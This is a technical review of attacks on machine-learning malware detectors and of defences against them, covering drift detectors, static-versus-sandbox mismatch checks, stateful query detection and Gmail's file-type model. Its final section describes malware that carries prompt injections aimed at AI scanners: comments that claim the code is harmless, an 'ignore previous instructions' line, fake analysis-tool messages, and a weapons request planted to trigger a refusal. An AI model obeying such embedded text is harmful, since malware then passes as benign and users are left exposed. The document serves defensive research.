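Barbero and colleagues describe detecting adversarial examples as a related task but did not test Transcendent against deliberate evasion. In the linear example, an app just inside the benign side gets low credibility but one pushed far inside gets high credibility, which suggests that Transcendent may miss attacks that go well past the boundary. HagDe has a similar problem with such attacks.

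In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked two drift detectors, Transcendent and CADE, together with a malware classifier. They knew of no earlier attacks on malware drift detectors. CADE uses an autoencoder to place files of the same class close together, then measures how far a new file lies from the centre of each class.

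The attacker knew 10% of the training data and built substitute models from it. For each attack, the attacker calculated a single set of changes to apply to every malicious file. These changes could only add features or increase their values. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled the file benign and the file was not among the 500 most drifted files of a later month. Those 500 files are a fairly generous allowance for the defender, about 8% of the month's Windows files or 12% of its Android apps.

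Against the classifier alone, the attacks succeeded between 71% and 100% of the time, and larger changes to the files generally made them more successful. With CADE added, very large changes could make the attacks less successful, because they moved files away from the centre of the benign class. Transcendent often gave different results for the same files. Suppose ordinary benign files lie about 2 units from the boundary and 1 unit from the centre of their class, and a manipulated file lies 9 units past the boundary, on the benign side, and 8 from the centre. CADE would score the file as unusual because it is far from the centre, while Transcendent would score it as strongly benign because it is far from the boundary.

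Transcendent was much easier to evade on Windows files when it used the inner layer of an ordinary classifier instead of CADE's type of autoencoder, which is trained to keep benign and malicious files far apart.

Yang and colleagues calculated the changes with either a substitute classifier or a substitute autoencoder, but never combined both in one objective. An attacker who did, as in the adaptive attacks on PAD, might do better. However, they changed feature lists, and the Android attacker could add any of 16,978 features, which may not be possible in a working app.

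*Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) describes an attack that is also designed to be inconspicuous. It alters the features of Windows malware to get a benign label, while extra terms in the objective limit how much the changes disturb the statistics a defender might monitor for drift.

### When new software looks like an attack

A new type of harmless app, a new malware family and a manipulated copy of old malware can all lie far from the training data. Smutz and Stavrou's method puts all three in the same uncertain band. The activation density estimates described earlier have the same problem, since they too measure only how unusual a file is.

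Natural change can also hide an increase in attacks. Suppose a store receives 10,000 apps a month, 50 of them manipulated, and its detector rejects 15% of ordinary apps and 80% of manipulated ones. The store then has about 1,490 ordinary apps and 40 manipulated ones to examine. If a new version of Android raises the rejection rate for ordinary apps to 25%, the store has about 1,000 more apps to examine. If the number of manipulated apps doubles instead, it has about 40 more. Someone watching only the total number of rejections would notice the first increase but probably miss the second.

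The right response depends on the cause. If the cause is harmless new apps, the model needs fresh training data and perhaps a higher threshold, although raising the threshold also makes it easier for attackers to avoid rejection. Retraining on rejected files gives attackers a way to influence the training data. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding altered benign files, correctly labelled, to the training data. In one Android test against the classifier alone, this raised the attack's success rate from 72% to 88%. Against CADE, adding more files sometimes made the attack less successful, because the autoencoder moved the altered files away from the centre of the benign class.

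Some systems adapt to drift instead of rejecting files. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) examines one that regularly realigns older, labelled Windows malware with newer, mostly unlabelled files. A standard gradient attack succeeded 28.6% of the time, and adversarial training reduced that to as little as 3.2%. As in McFadden and colleagues' tests, updates alone did not make a classifier robust.

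Recent triage systems combine several of these signs. *EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) uses entropy, disagreement between models and a measure of novelty to decide whether to accept a label automatically. In tests pooled across three datasets, the system accepted 93.12% of files, and 0.136% of the accepted labels were wrong. It can send the other files for review, pass them to stronger models or mark them as possibly new, but it has no separate category for manipulated files. An analyst would still have to work out which of those files had been manipulated, and may never see a manipulated file if every model confidently gives it the same label.

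## Comparing what a file looks like with what it does

Checking whether models agree doesn't help if they all rely on the same misleading features. Running the file gives the defender evidence that is harder to disguise.

Static analysis examines a file without running it. For a Windows program, this covers the headers, text strings, raw bytes and the list of functions the program imports from the system. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox and records what it does, such as which processes it starts, which files it creates and which settings it changes. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trident* that malware authors can easily change static features without changing a program's behaviour. It is much harder to change the behaviour and still do the intended harm.

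Much of what attackers add to malware never runs. Pierazzi and colleagues kept their added code inactive, and BagAmmo adds function calls that the app never makes. The Windows attack in *Learning to Look Benign* only adds entries to a program's list of imported functions. Adding twenty entries cut a static detector's detection rate from 87.5% to 30%. But a program can import a function without calling it, so a sandbox could still record the original behaviour. A file that looks harmless but behaves like malware is suspicious partly because the mismatch suggests that someone has disguised it.

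### What a mismatch check could compare

The simplest check uses two models. Let *s*(*z*) be a static model's estimate of the probability that file *z* is malicious, and *b*(*z*) the estimate of a model that reads the sandbox record. The adversary detector's score is the difference:

*g*(*z*) = *b*(*z*) − *s*(*z*)

It flags the file if *g*(*z*) is above τ. This differs from counting votes within one ensemble because the two models use different evidence. It also differs from pooling, in which one classifier uses both kinds of evidence to decide whether the file is malicious. If two files behave the same way, a pooled model usually rates the more benign-looking one as less suspicious, whereas a mismatch check rates it as more suspicious.

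The table shows both methods applied to the hypothetical wallpaper app that secretly sends text messages, using invented scores. The pooled model averages the two estimates and classifies a file as malicious if the average is above 0.50. The mismatch check also uses a threshold of 0.50.

| File | Static estimate | Sandbox estimate | Pooled average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper app, original | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
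| Eight harmless items added | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Items added, no messages sent in the sandbox | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| Honest app that sends text reminders | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The added items fool the pooled model but not the mismatch check. But the check misses the version that stays inactive and wrongly flags the reminder app. It is also useful only when the sandbox evidence is inconclusive. If the sandbox estimate were 0.99, the defender could block the app on its behaviour alone.

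A more specific check would look for permissions that an Android app requests but never uses in the sandbox, such as calendar access. ADD also looks for features that don't fit together, but it reads all of them from the file without running it.

A defender could also measure what share of a file's code runs. Suppose a malicious app has 4,000 functions, 800 of which run in the sandbox, and an attacker adds 2,000 inactive ones. The share that runs falls from 20% to about 13%. If benign apps often run only 10% to 15% of their functions in a short test, the defender can learn very little from that drop.

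### Studies that pool the evidence

Published studies that test whether a mismatch between static and dynamic evidence can reveal manipulated malware are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. Most studies that use both kinds of evidence combine them to classify ordinary malware more accurately.

Trident combines a static classifier, a set of rules about behaviour and a language model that reads sandbox reports. The language model also wrote the rules, using reports on known malware. On Windows files from the 12 months after its training data, Trident caught 96.4% of malware with a false positive rate of 0.03%. The static classifier alone caught 93.6% with a false positive rate of 0.10%.

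Trident runs the language model only when the static classifier and the rules disagree, and then takes a majority vote. It uses the disagreement to get another opinion on whether the file is malware, not as evidence that someone has manipulated it. If the rules are inconclusive and the language model classifies the behaviour as malicious, the vote is tied when the static classifier puts the probability of malware below 50%, and Trident labels the file benign. A mismatch check would instead treat the low static estimate as a warning. Ties decide only 1.2% of Trident's verdicts on ordinary files, but an attacker could try to produce one.

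The Trident results also show that a mismatch can occur without manipulation. The static classifier gave one malicious file a score of only 0.36, although several of the behaviour rules matched it. Saul and colleagues attribute the classifier's mistake to its training data, which did not include the file's malware family.

*Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (2026) compares pooling with a disagreement rule, though both of its views are static. They come from two decompilers, which turn a compiled program back into readable code. Giving a language model both outputs at once worked at least as well as a rule based on disagreement between its verdicts on each output. In some cases, only the two outputs together contained enough evidence to identify malware. A disagreement rule misses such files because both separate verdicts are benign.

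Sandbox evidence doesn't always help when a model combines it with static evidence. *MARS* (2026) tests language models on 20 selected programs. When sandbox evidence was added, one set-up flagged all seven malicious Windows programs, up from five, but five of the seven malicious Linux programs, down from six.

### PlatPal: one document on two operating systems

Xu and Kim (2017), in *PlatPal*, tested a mismatch check on manipulated files, but it compares a file's behaviour on two systems, not its appearance with its behaviour. PlatPal opens a PDF in the same version of Adobe's reader on Windows and on a Mac. A harmless document should behave the same way on both. A malicious one usually exploits a bug in the reader, and the exploit depends on details such as how the system arranges memory or names its files. An attack that takes over the reader on Windows may therefore crash it on a Mac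 or do nothing.

PlatPal records the reader's internal steps, including how it parses the document, runs scripts and draws the page. It also records crashes, file changes, network connections and any programs the reader starts. If the records from the two systems differ, PlatPal labels the document malicious. If the reader crashes on both systems but the records otherwise match, PlatPal labels it suspicious.

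None of the 1,030 harmless documents in the test caused a difference, so the false alarm rate for similar documents is probably below about 0.3%. But only 32 of them contained JavaScript, which almost all the malicious documents used. For harmless documents with JavaScript, the result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 9%.

Of 320 malicious documents, 209 behaved differently on the two systems and 34 crashed the reader on both. PlatPal labeled the remaining 77 benign. Xu and Kim found that 36 of these seemed to target other versions of the reader. Another 19 may have been harmless, since only one of 48 antivirus products had flagged them. Two tried to contact a server that didn't answer, and the researchers could not explain the other 20.

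They then used EvadeML, the attack that Xu, Qi and Evans had used against PDFrate, to alter 30 documents that both PlatPal and PDFrate had detected. They altered each one until PDFrate classified it as benign. PlatPal still detected all 30. EvadeML changes a document's structure, which PDFrate uses to classify it, but leaves the exploit working, so the documents still behaved differently on the two systems.

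This is good evidence that a disguise aimed at a static classifier can leave suspicious behaviour in place, but the attacker didn't know about PlatPal. An adaptive attacker could find out which system the document is running on and use an exploit made for that system. PlatPal tries to catch this by running scripts one statement at a time and comparing the results, so a script that checks the operating system would itself produce a difference. Xu and Kim acknowledge that an attacker might find a less direct way to identify the system, such as timing an operation.

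The two-system test works for documents because the same PDF opens on both systems. Most Windows programs won't run on a Mac, so to test programs this way, a defender would need another pair of environments in which benign programs behave the same way.

### Honest programs that don't match

Some legitimate programs do things that their files don't show, because their developers have packed them. Packing compresses or encrypts a program's code, and the program unpacks itself when it runs. Companies use packing to make files smaller or to protect their code from copying. The file given to a static model contains mainly the unpacking routine and scrambled data, while the sandbox records what the unpacked program does. A check that compares the functions listed in the file with the functions the program calls could therefore flag legitimate software.

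Malware authors use packing too. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) describes a strong association between packing and malware, and examines whether static classifiers learn to recognise packing instead of harmful code. It treats packed benign files as a separate group because even a small imbalance between packed and unpacked files can mislead a classifier. A mismatch check needs the same precaution, because its measured false positive rate could be much too low if few of the benign files in its tests are packed.

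Unused code can also cause a mismatch between a harmless file's appearance and its behavior. A developer who needs one function may include a whole library, and the rest never runs. An app may also request access to the microphone for a feature that nobody opens during the test. The extra code and the unused permission both look like something an attacker might add to mislead a detector.

Even a direct comparison of two verdicts will flag some benign programs. When Saul and colleagues used a language model to classify programs from their sandbox reports alone, it wrongly labelled 8.8% of benign ones malicious. One was a signed program that changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which the model treated as suspicious. In the training data, 158 of 7,006 benign programs (2.3%) matched a rule for that behaviour. A static model would probably classify many such programs as benign, so a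 mismatch check would flag them as possible disguised malware.

### Staying inactive in the sandbox

Malware that does nothing harmful in the sandbox leaves no suspicious behaviour to compare with its appearance. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) notes that many malware families change their behaviour when they detect a sandbox, a virtual machine or a debugging tool. Others wait before acting. In August 2026, TechRadar's *New Windows malware lays dormant until a custom command activates it* described SLEEPWALKER, an implant disguised as part of an antivirus product. It can stay idle for weeks until it receives a specially made network signal. A sandbox that runs each file for a few minutes would probably record nothing suspicious.

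Saul and colleagues found that the great majority of the malware their behaviour rules missed had very short sandbox reports. Some of the programs had crashed, and others may have detected the sandbox. The static classifier could still read these files, which is one reason Trident combines both kinds of evidence. But if an attacker has also disguised the file's static features, both kinds of evidence will look benign.

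A defender could treat inactivity as a warning, an idea that *When Malware Does Math* (Hacioglu, 2026) also raises. It is odd for a large program to start and then do almost nothing. But a harmless program may also do very little if it is waiting for a password, a missing component or a connection to its company's server. To set a threshold, the defender would need to know how often harmless programs produce short activity reports.

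Researchers have developed ways to make evasive malware expose more of its behavior, for example by changing the sandbox or by finding the code that checks for one. Waiting to act can also make malware less useful to its author. Xu and Kim argue that a malicious document that acts only after complicated user input will infect fewer people. This drawback matters less for malware like SLEEPWALKER, whose operator can choose when to activate it.

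### The cost of fooling both views

Having to disguise both a file's appearance and its behaviour makes an attacker's job harder, but only if the behaviour detector works. In a preliminary test in *MAB-Malware* (2020), the researchers altered 30 ransomware programs to evade static classifiers. All 30 also got past the behaviour detector of one commercial antivirus product and encrypted the files on the test machine, although the researchers had expected antivirus products to stop the programs once they ran.

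The clearest measurements come from two attacks on a classifier for Windows programs that combines 20,000 yes/no features for text strings with the sequence of API calls recorded in a sandbox. In *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) trained a substitute model and used it to choose what to add. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers*, Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues (2018) submitted altered programs repeatedly and saw only whether the classifier labeled them malicious or benign. The table shows the attack success rates.

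| What the attacker changed | What the classifier read | 2017 attack | 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| API calls | API calls | 96.03% | 89.67% |
| Strings | Strings | 77.33% | 88.31% |
| API calls | both | 45.95% | 23.76% |
| Strings | both | 68.66% | 28.25% |
| API calls and strings | both | 82.27% | 90.06% |

Adding a second kind of evidence made most attacks that changed only one kind much less successful, but it gave little protection against attacks that changed both. Under those attacks in the 2018 tests, the pooled classifier was about as easy to fool as one that used only one kind of evidence.

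The 68.66% in the 2017 column shows a weakness of pooling. Those programs behaved as before, but the harmless strings added to them often outweighed their behaviour. A separate behaviour model would probably have caught most of them, since its accuracy on unaltered files was 92.48%. A defender could therefore do better by blocking any file that either model flags as malicious, though this would also block every harmless file that either model flags by mistake.

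That rule might offer little protection against an attacker who changes both views. The 2017 attack fooled the API-call model 96.03% of the time and the string model 77.33%. If success against one model were unrelated to success against the other, about 74% of the altered programs would fool both. This rough estimate suggests that the attacker would still succeed with most programs. It also leaves out sandbox evasion, because Rosenberg and colleagues removed from their data programs that tried to detect the sandbox.

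Changing what a program appears to do can also break it. *Tarallo* (2025) presents an attack that alters the behaviour a sandbox records, and the altered malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. The failures are a real drawback for an attacker, who can still test the result and try again.

Nobody appears to have measured the total effort needed to evade a mismatch check. Rosenberg and colleagues report that attacking both kinds of feature did not significantly increase the share of API calls they had to add, but they give no figures. That share also leaves out the time an attacker spends building and testing the program, and the number of versions the attacker must submit before one gets through.

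## Detecting the attacker's repeated queries

Nearly all the detectors described so far judge each file on its own. But an attacker without a copy of the classifier usually has to try many versions of a file before one gets through. AdvDroidZero, for example, chooses each change based on the verdict on the last version. The classifier's operator receives all these versions and can look for a suspicious series of submissions, even if no single file looks manipulated.

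Researchers call such a defence stateful, because it keeps a record of earlier queries. The adversary detector's score then depends on this history *H* as well as the file, and the detector flags a file if *g*(*z*, *H*) > τ. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed the idea for image classifiers. Its system compares each new image with the 50 most similar ones from the same account, and cancels the account if they are too close to the new image on average. Attackers often submit hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users have little reason to do. Blacklight, a later system, compares each image with the recent queries of all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker.

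### Why similarity is a weak signal for malware

Versions of an attacked image stay close together, but versions of a malicious app can be far apart because its author can add many harmless features. Suppose the author submits one version with 70 added features and another with 70 different ones. These two versions differ in 140 features, whereas two apps with 50 features each differ in only 100 even if they have nothing in common.

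In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) adapted three existing stateful defences to malware and found that none worked well. The simplest flags a file that differs from an earlier one in fewer than ten features, so attackers can easily evade it by adding or replacing many features at once.

Comparing whole files has a similar problem. A fuzzy hash is a short fingerprint that changes only slightly when a file changes slightly. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested three fuzzy-hash defences on altered Windows malware, with every original in the defender's database. More than half the attacks got past each defence at a false positive rate of 1%, and nearly all did at 0.1%. However, that test compared altered files with their originals, and an attacker's successive attempts might resemble one another more closely than they resemble the original.

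### How MalProtect scores a submission

However much the author adds, every version must keep the features that the malicious behaviour needs. MalProtect, the defence that Rashid and Such designed, therefore counts shared features as well as differences. It keeps the latest 10,000 queries from all users in one list and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. For each new file it calculates six scores, called threat indicators, which all have the form

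score = (value for the new file − reference value) / reference value

except that the first has its sign reversed, so that a short distance gives a high score. The references come either from the training data or from the query history. In the second case, the reference is the history's average plus three standard deviations, which few ordinary files should exceed. The table applies the indicators to the second version of the app above, with invented reference values.

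| Indicator | Value for the new file | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distance to the nearest earlier query | 140 | 76, average distance in training data | −0.84 |
| 2. Most features shared with an earlier query | 60 | 12, average in training data | 4.00 |
| 3A. Number of features | 130 | 50, average in training data | 1.60 |
| 3B. Number of features | 130 | 112, from the query history | 0.16 |
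| 4A. Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 12 | 8, highest in training data | 0.50 |
| 4B. Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 12 | 9, from the query history | 0.33 |

The distance indicator alone would make this file look unusually harmless, but the shared features give it away. (Rashid and Such describe the scores as lying between 0 and 1, although the formulas can give values outside that range, as they do here.)

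Another model, either a logistic regression or a small neural network, takes the six scores and predicts whether an attack is under way. Rashid and Such trained it on more than 1,000 examples from simulated histories, so the defender doesn't have to guess how much weight to give each indicator. If the model predicts an attack, MalProtect returns "malicious" without using the classifier. This behavior, called conservative mode, also hides from the attacker which part of the system flagged the file.

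Indicator 4A had the most influence on the prediction in every version of MalProtect, while the similarity indicators mattered less. But 4A compares the file only with training data, not with the query history, so MalProtect's strongest signal is the same reconstruction error that earlier detectors applied to single files. In the Drebin tests, MalProtect detected attacks after about two queries, which left little history to analyze. Running it with only indicators 3A and 4A would show how much the history adds.

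### Results on Android and Windows features

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two Android collections, Drebin and a set of AndroZoo apps from 2017 and 2018, and on a Windows collection called SLEIPNIR, which describes programs by their API calls. MalProtect protected six classifiers in turn, each of which already had some defence, such as adversarial training or a vote among several models. The attacks started from about 230 malicious files per collection and changed only feature lists, but the researchers reversed any change that would have broken a real program.

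Two of the attackers didn't know about MalProtect. The first saw only the verdicts. It succeeded more than 70% of the time on average without a stateful defence, and at most about 18% of the time with MalProtect. The second also had the classifiers' training data and knew which features were common in benign files. The table shows this attacker's success rates. PRADA checks whether the distances between queries follow their usual statistical pattern, and SD is the 2019 image defence adapted to malware.

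| Collection | No stateful defence | Fewer than ten differences | PRADA | SD | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| Drebin | 91% | 71.3% | 62% | 69.9% | 6% |

The comparison is approximate because the columns report different measures. The first gives the peak of the average across the six classifiers, the middle columns give overall averages, and the last gives the reduced rate in MalProtect's best case. Still, MalProtect's lead is large on all three collections.

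### False alarms from ordinary submissions

MalProtect's false positive rate stayed close to that of the classifier alone on all three collections, and its accuracy stayed above 90%. PRADA wrongly flagged so many benign files that its fairly good result on Windows means little.

In these measurements, manipulated files made up between 10% and 90% of the queries, and the rest were half benign and half malicious. An app store would normally receive far fewer manipulated files. The researchers also drew the benign files at random, whereas real submissions are often related because developers upload new versions of the same app and many apps start from a common template. A developer whose harmless app was wrongly blocked might revise and resubmit it until it passed, as an attacker would.

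Related submissions cause many false alarms in image defences. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and stills from camera feeds. On ImageNet, Blacklight's false positive rate averaged 42%, mostly because the stills resembled one another. Retuning Blacklight removed the false alarms, but it then caught only 54% of the attack queries.

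Their own system finds groups of similar images, then checks whether the classifier's scores follow a trend. In an attack, each query builds on earlier answers, so the scores drift, while the scores for camera stills do not. This lowered the false positive rate to 6% and still caught essentially all the attack queries. A trend check might not help the developer of the wrongly blocked app, though, since that app's malware score would also fall from one version to the next.

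### MalProtect against an adaptive attacker

Rashid and Such also tested an attacker with complete knowledge of MalProtect, who tried to make each query look ordinary and unlike the ones before it. They ran this attack only on the two Android collections because it required removing features, and the Windows data allowed only adding them. The classifier was an adversarially trained network.

The attacker did not get past MalProtect much more often than the unaware attackers had, and in some cases did so less often. Rashid and Such think that trying to look ordinary probably removed some of the benign features needed to fool the classifier. This suggests that the attack's two aims conflicted, as they did in the first adaptive attacks on several image detectors. The attack also did not search directly for changes that would lower the indicators' scores, although an attacker with full knowledge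 could.

An attacker with copies of both models would have little need for repeated queries, because they could test every version in private and submit only the one that works. The history would then contain no earlier attempts to compare it with, so MalProtect could detect the file only by its size, its reconstruction error or a chance resemblance to another query.

### Attacks on four stateful defences

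Stronger adaptive attacks have defeated other stateful defences. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted six existing query attacks and tested them on four defences, including Blacklight. The original attacks had never succeeded against Blacklight. For every combination of defence and dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% or more of the time. The defences shared a weakness in that their own responses revealed which queries they treated as too similar.

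Making Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold increased its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Feng and colleagues combined Blacklight with a second defence, one attack succeeded 95% of the time.

One of the four defences protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. *IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting*, which predates MalProtect, presented this defence and reported a detection rate of 93.1%. Five of the six adapted attacks succeeded against it at least 97% of the time, and the sixth succeeded 30% of the time. The defence was already weak, since one ordinary attack had succeeded 91% of the time.

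However, this defence turns a program's code into a grid of numbers and treats it as an image. The attacks changed values in the grid without having to produce a working program. Rashid and Such found that three query attacks from image research never succeeded when every feature had to be 0 or 1 and the malware had to keep working. Two of the three were the standard versions of attacks that Feng and colleagues had adapted. On the same classifier, an attack designed for malware succeeded more than 80% of the time.

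The near-total success rates are therefore poor evidence about real malware, but the weakness behind them may still matter. In a preliminary test on text, where, as with malware, an attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes, an adapted attack succeeded against Blacklight 78% of the time, compared with 0% for the ordinary version. Feng and colleagues did not test MalProtect, which probably reveals less than Blacklight because its response to an attack looks like any other malware verdict.

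### Judging the whole sequence

Newer image defences look for patterns across many queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new image to the most similar earlier ones. An attack's queries form a tree that spreads out from one image and then moves on to the next, while ordinary queries form no regular shape. Feng and colleagues' attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against this system, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight, and the system's false positive rate was 0.04%. But both adaptive strategies tested predate the defence, so neither was designed to disguise the tree. Lee and colleagues also tested their system against the attacks from 2023. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also aims to catch an attack in progress, by studying how each query updates the last.

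Any defence that detects repeated queries has to trade missed attacks against false alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these defences.

Malware attacks may also use too few queries for these methods to detect them. The system by Lee and colleagues checks for a trend only after at least 15 similar queries, and it needed an average of up to 20 or 45 queries to identify an attack, depending on the dataset. In the ADD tests, AdvDroidZero usually fooled undefended classifiers within ten queries.

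### When the defender can see the attempts

A query history is useful only if the attacker's attempts reach the defender. App stores and online scanning services receive every file they check, and some of those files come from serious attackers. Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015), in *Needles in a haystack*, found that malware from well-known targeted attacks had reached their sandbox months or years before anyone detected it. But if an antivirus program checks files only on the customer's computer and reports nothing back, the defender never learns of the attempts.

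The defender must also be able to tell which queries belong together. Feng and colleagues beat the 2019 image defence by spreading queries over an average of 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack. MalProtect's shared history avoids that problem, but a service that receives a million files a day would replace all 10,000 entries about every 14 minutes. Rashid and Such acknowledge that an attacker might spread out the queries to outlast the history, though this would take time and some knowledge of its size. A longer history would slow the system down, because the time needed to check a file grows in proportion to the number of stored queries. Checking a file against 10,000 queries took at most 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, so a full day's history could take 40 to 60 seconds per file on the same hardware.

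Failed attempts set an attacker back more when accounts are hard to replace, because a query flagged as harmful may lead to a suspended account (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023, *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*). Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), the few hundred that remain are still more than enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that these attacks can also need millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones.

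An attacker who starts from a detected malware file and stops at the first benign verdict gets a malicious verdict on every attempt except the last. Nine malicious uploads from a new developer would stand out in an app store, but not on a scanning service, where security companies routinely submit malware.

Finally, detecting repeated queries works only if the attacker has no good private substitute for the classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) distinguishes attacks that query the deployed system from transfer attacks, in which the attacker fools one classifier and then submits the same file to another. In a transfer attack, the defender may receive only the finished file. The 2019 proposal combined stateful detection with a separate defence against transfer attacks, and Feng and colleagues left such attacks out of their tests. Rashid and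 Such included transferred samples when they measured MalProtect's accuracy, but those samples came from attacks not designed for malware and were fairly easy to detect. McFadden and colleagues' attacker, who practised on a substitute before attacking the real classifier, would be a harder test.

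## Deployed systems and reports from the field

Google published Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, and for a time Gmail's malware scanner ran the same version, so an attacker could download a private copy of one of the scanner's models. In October 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported what an attacker could do with that copy.

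### Sending malware to the wrong scanner

Thorough scanning takes too much time and computing power to run on every attachment. Gmail first compares a file with known signatures, then uses Magika and other tools to identify its type, and finally sends it to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner that isn't built for PDFs, and the attacker won't have to fool the PDF scanner.

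Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues searched for small changes to those bytes that would make Magika misidentify the file type. They changed only parts that don't affect how the file opens or runs. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases across seven common formats, including PDFs, Word documents and Linux programs. With no limit on the number of changed bytes, the attack always worked.

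They also emailed one altered malicious PDF through Gmail, with the Gmail team's permission, and it arrived in a second account they controlled. This test was narrower than a reader might expect from the 90% figure, because they picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They also had to remove its file extension, because Gmail seemed to send anything ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's classification. Some computers can't tell which program should open a file without an extension, though one running Ubuntu opened it. The test shows that malware could get through this way, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen.

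Google then needed a private version of the model that would resist attacks built on the public one. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point cut the success rate of ten-byte attacks from 90% to 35%, but attackers who trained several substitute models regained most of the loss. Changing which bytes the model reads failed for the same reason. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when they changed up to 15. Gmail handles so many files that even a small drop in accuracy affects many users.

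The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. One round leaves enough of a pattern for the model to learn from, but an attacker without the key can't easily predict what a small change will do. In the test, the attacker trained 512 substitute models with other keys, and attacks that changed 50 bytes then succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

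This defence makes the file-type model harder to fool but doesn't flag manipulated files, so a file that still fools the model goes to the wrong scanner. The study didn't test a detector for manipulated files, which might have let the system send doubtful files to several scanners.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key, but Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed with both the key and the model, or with a very large number of queries.

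### Malware with text for AI analysts

Some newer scanning systems extract readable text from a file, such as comments and error messages, and use a language model to judge whether the file is malicious. The model receives the defender's instructions and the attacker's text together, so it may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. Deliberately placing such a sentence in the file is called prompt injection.

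Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, surveyed 84 samples of adversarially manipulated malware for Cisco Talos, a security research group. The samples came from four families and were collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment telling AI systems that the script only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. The same comment later appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors.

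Some malware contains text meant to disrupt analysis by AI models. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a sample, known as Skynet, with a prompt instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and reply that there was no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 continued their analysis anyway, according to Tech Monitor. SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a Mac program linked to North Korea that imitates the internal messages of an AI analysis tool. Its 38 fake messages report memory faults, expired credentials and other failures, and were meant to make the tool abandon its analysis, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*.

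A third approach is to make the model refuse. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads a program that installs further malware. A comment in the script asks for help building a nuclear weapon but has no effect when the script runs. ESET concluded that the group wanted an AI scanner to decline the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. According to Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, UAC-0099 has handed targets to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

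### Why a refusal is not a clean verdict

A model that refuses to answer hasn't assessed the code. The refusal helps the attacker only if the surrounding system handles it badly, for example by blocking only the files that the model labels malicious. Under that rule, a refusal, a crash or a timeout has the same effect as a benign label.

A safer system would record "no verdict" and send the file to a sandbox, another scanner or a person, as deferred mode does when the adversary detector flags a file. It should do the same when the model has processed only part of a file. ESET mentions a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would reach its input limit before the malicious script.

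A language model's refusal does not affect other kinds of analysis. A group of infected Python packages known as Hades, found in June 2026, carried text about biological and nuclear weapons. According to SC Media, the security company Socket judged that the text would not get past signatures or behavioural rules but could work against a system that naively relies on a language model first.

Deferring these files still has drawbacks. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, points out that refusals can slow or halt an investigation, and that waiting for a person may give an intruder time to finish the attack. Bianco wants security teams to set their own limits on what their models will discuss rather than accept the provider's. That should reduce refusals, but it wouldn't help against text that persuades the model to give a wrong answer.

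A model's refusal to analyze a file isn't proof of an attack. When Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work, higher settings sometimes led to blocked responses. Harmless files on sensitive subjects could also trigger refusals. An operator who treated every refusal as a sign of an attack would block some of these files.

### Using the text as evidence

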